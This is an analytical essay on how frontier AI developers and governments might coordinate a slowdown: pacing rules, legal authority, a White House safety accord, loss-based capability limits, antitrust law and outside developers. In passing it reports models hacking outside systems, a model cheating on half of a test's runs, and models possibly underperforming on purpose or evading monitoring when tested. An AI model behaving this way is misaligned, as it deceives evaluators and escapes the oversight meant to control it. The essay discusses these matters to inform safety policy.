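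Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the letter's signatories. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. But rivals can easily agree to ask for the ability to slow down, because asking doesn't require any of them to give anything up.

In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week later, Kokotajlo's group suggests four rules that the American government could impose without waiting for China:

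1. In a temporary pause, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models.
2. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5 percent for capability research.
3. Companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
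4. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, which would have to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

Under the second rule, officials may be unable to tell safety research from capability research. Publication solves this problem by giving companies little reason to use the safety share to improve their models, since a company that did so would pay the whole cost and then have to give the results to its competitors.

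The second rule would not bring American rivals closer together. A leader with twice as much computing power as its rival would still have twice as much for research. Its lead would grow when measured in months. If both companies slowed to a fifth of their former speed, a follower three months behind would need fifteen months to reach the leader's present position.

The third rule might narrow the gap, because companies would probably sell their models before they could use them for research. Followers could then work with the same AI as the leader, unless the leader's terms of sale prevented it. *AI 2027* depends on OpenBrain keeping its best research AI to itself, an advantage this rule would mostly remove.

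The number of developers matters most for the fourth rule. Kokotajlo's group suggests the 1 percent limit assuming three frontier companies. If each runs exactly that risk, independently of the others, the total risk reaches 42 percent after 18 months. It reaches 60 percent with five companies over the same period, or with three companies over 30 months. So the regulator would have to tighten the limit whenever a company joined the frontier or takeoff lasted longer than expected.

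The group prefers this last rule if assessors can apply it well, because it rewards companies for making their systems safer as well as for going slowly. But it would give a dishonest government more power, because officials could punish a company they disliked by exaggerating its risk, whereas anyone can check whether a company has met a fixed share of computing power.

### Legal power and access

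Kokotajlo's group thinks the US government could already require pacing with almost no preparation. Several readers of the AI Futures Project's blog disagree, and one makes a detailed case, though in a comment rather than a published legal analysis. No federal statute mentions limits on training runs or on how companies divide their computing power, so the government would have to stretch an older law. The Supreme Court has refused to let the president use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for peacetime tariffs. Using the Defense Production Act would mean restricting the work of data centres under a law meant to increase factory production.

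The same reader estimates that passing a new law and turning it into an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Members of the project expect an automated coder between 2027 and 2030, so the rule could easily arrive too late.

Others replied that Congress can pass emergency laws in days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001, and that the government had already coerced AI companies in 2026 without a law written for the purpose. They have a point, since the Commerce Department did make Anthropic withdraw two models. But it is much easier to see whether a company is selling a model than what it is doing with its own computers.

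Access seems to me a more serious problem than the choice of rule. Auditors would need to work inside the companies, and METR's access to Anthropic, for example, is voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings did it no harm, then withdraw access when an audit threatened to stop a training run. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks, and AI auditors would need a similar right.

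### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of protection:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
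- A separate internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The last layer addresses the risk that executives will dismiss internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. With a committee of this kind, the warnings should also reach the directors.

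The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The Accord's main strength is that it covers so many developers. xAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs, accepted the same audits as OpenAI, whose model cheated least. But so many companies probably agreed only because they had to give up so little; as Gan points out, none of them has to slow down.

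### Limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed what the Accord lacks. In November, Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea on 30 November. They argue that the limits should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing one (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it uses this to argue for shared rules.

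Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has $N$ words and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If training raises that probability to one half, perplexity falls to 2. Models predict pieces of words rather than whole words, but perplexity works the same way.

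A limit on loss could take effect very soon. If developers set it 0.05 below the best current model's loss, they would take more than two years to reach it at OpenAI's pace before February 2026. At the later pace that Cotra and Denain measured, they would take less than four months.

The leader would reach the limit first and have to wait, so followers could catch up. But if each developer may continue once its own safeguards are good enough, the one with the best safety research would pull ahead. That would give developers a strong incentive to compete on safety, and would also tempt every company to exaggerate its safeguards. Altman and Brockman have not proposed who would check the safeguards, where to put the first limit or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules.

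On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, because it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, the more capable model.

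Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the model is no less capable. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) warns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and might then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

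Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These properties relate more directly to the dangers, but they are harder to measure, and a model may deliberately underperform if it detects signs of a test. The choice of measure also affects competition, because a limit first restrains whichever company leads on that measure. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore disagree about it for commercial as well as scientific reasons.

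### Few parties and close rivals

An agreement is easier to reach and keep when it has fewer parties. Three companies form three pairs that have to trust each other, five form ten pairs, and twenty form 190. A single company that cheats can also end a voluntary agreement, because the others may go back to racing. If each company has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 86 percent with three companies and 60 percent with ten.

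Adding developers makes a joint slowdown harder to agree on, a drawback often left out of the close-second thesis. Governments can reduce this problem because they can bind companies that would never agree with one another. Plan A, for example, has many developers but only two main negotiators. Each additional government adds difficulties, though, and the United States and China might struggle even to agree on auditors.

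Developers that are close rivals have good reasons to sign an agreement to slow down together. None has to give up a long lead, and each has the expertise to judge what the others are doing. A developer two years ahead might think a common limit would help its competitors at its expense.

Once the leading developers have signed an agreement to slow down, it is harder to enforce if their capabilities are close. Suppose all but one company stop, and that company secretly continues at full speed for two months before auditors notice. It would now lead if it had started level with the others, but would still be behind if it had started six months behind. Auditors therefore have to detect violations much faster when the companies are close together.

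A breakdown of the agreement would also be more dangerous between developers that are nearly level. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, evenly matched rivals take the least care. After a long slowdown, they might also have a large stock of chips ready for rapid development. Kokotajlo's group compares unused computing power to "dry tinder". In Plan A, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy the chips if the agreement fails.

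### Competition law

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slowdown by themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, regardless of motive.

Safety is not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that companies and professions can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that said they had to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

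European authorities also object to joint limits on technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that a cartel can be illegal even if it doesn't fix prices, though it differs from an AI safety agreement because the companies were holding back a benefit to the public.

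The antitrust risk varies between the plans. American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government, as the July signatories did. The President's signature on the Accord does not make the companies immune, and courts would probably weigh the benefits of its audits and safety standards against any harm to competition. Altman and Brockman's proposal carries the most risk, because a shared limit on capability restricts how good a company's product can be. Developers would be safer adopting the limit independently, but a court could still infer an agreement from their public invitations and matching behaviour.

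A government rule would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. The Defense Production Act also lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it to slow down AI would be more unusual, and somebody would probably challenge it in court.

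Competition law therefore pushes companies back towards the government, which means delays. Three companies that control the whole frontier can agree more easily than ten, but their agreement also looks more like a cartel.

### Developers outside the agreement

Any developer that doesn't join the slowdown gains on those that do. *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lag because Chinese developers depend on American models and methods, so a US pause would slow them down too.

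This gives a simple limit on what an American slowdown can achieve alone. Suppose China needs twelve months to reach the present American level, and the United States continues at a fraction $f$ of China's speed. China catches up after

$$T = \frac{12}{1-f} \text{ months}$$

If the United States stops, China catches up in a year. If it goes at half of China's speed, it stays ahead for two years but makes a year's worth of progress in that time. Either way, it gains twelve months compared with going at China's pace, and can only choose when to use them. Kokotajlo's group would save most of the delay for the later part of takeoff, when the danger is greater and better AIs can help with safety research.

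The calculation assumes that China's speed stays the same. China might also slow down if its leaders share the fear of losing control. Or American companies might use the pause to improve their security, so that China could steal less and the lead would last longer. But if Chinese developers found better methods themselves, the United States would have less than a year.

Small developers matter less at first because they lack the chips to reach the frontier, but they matter more as training gets cheaper. No agreement between companies can bind a developer that refuses to join. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea built them after leaving it. The world has lived with those exceptions, but the draft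 treats even one superintelligence built by a country outside the proposed treaty as a danger comparable to a mass nuclear exchange.
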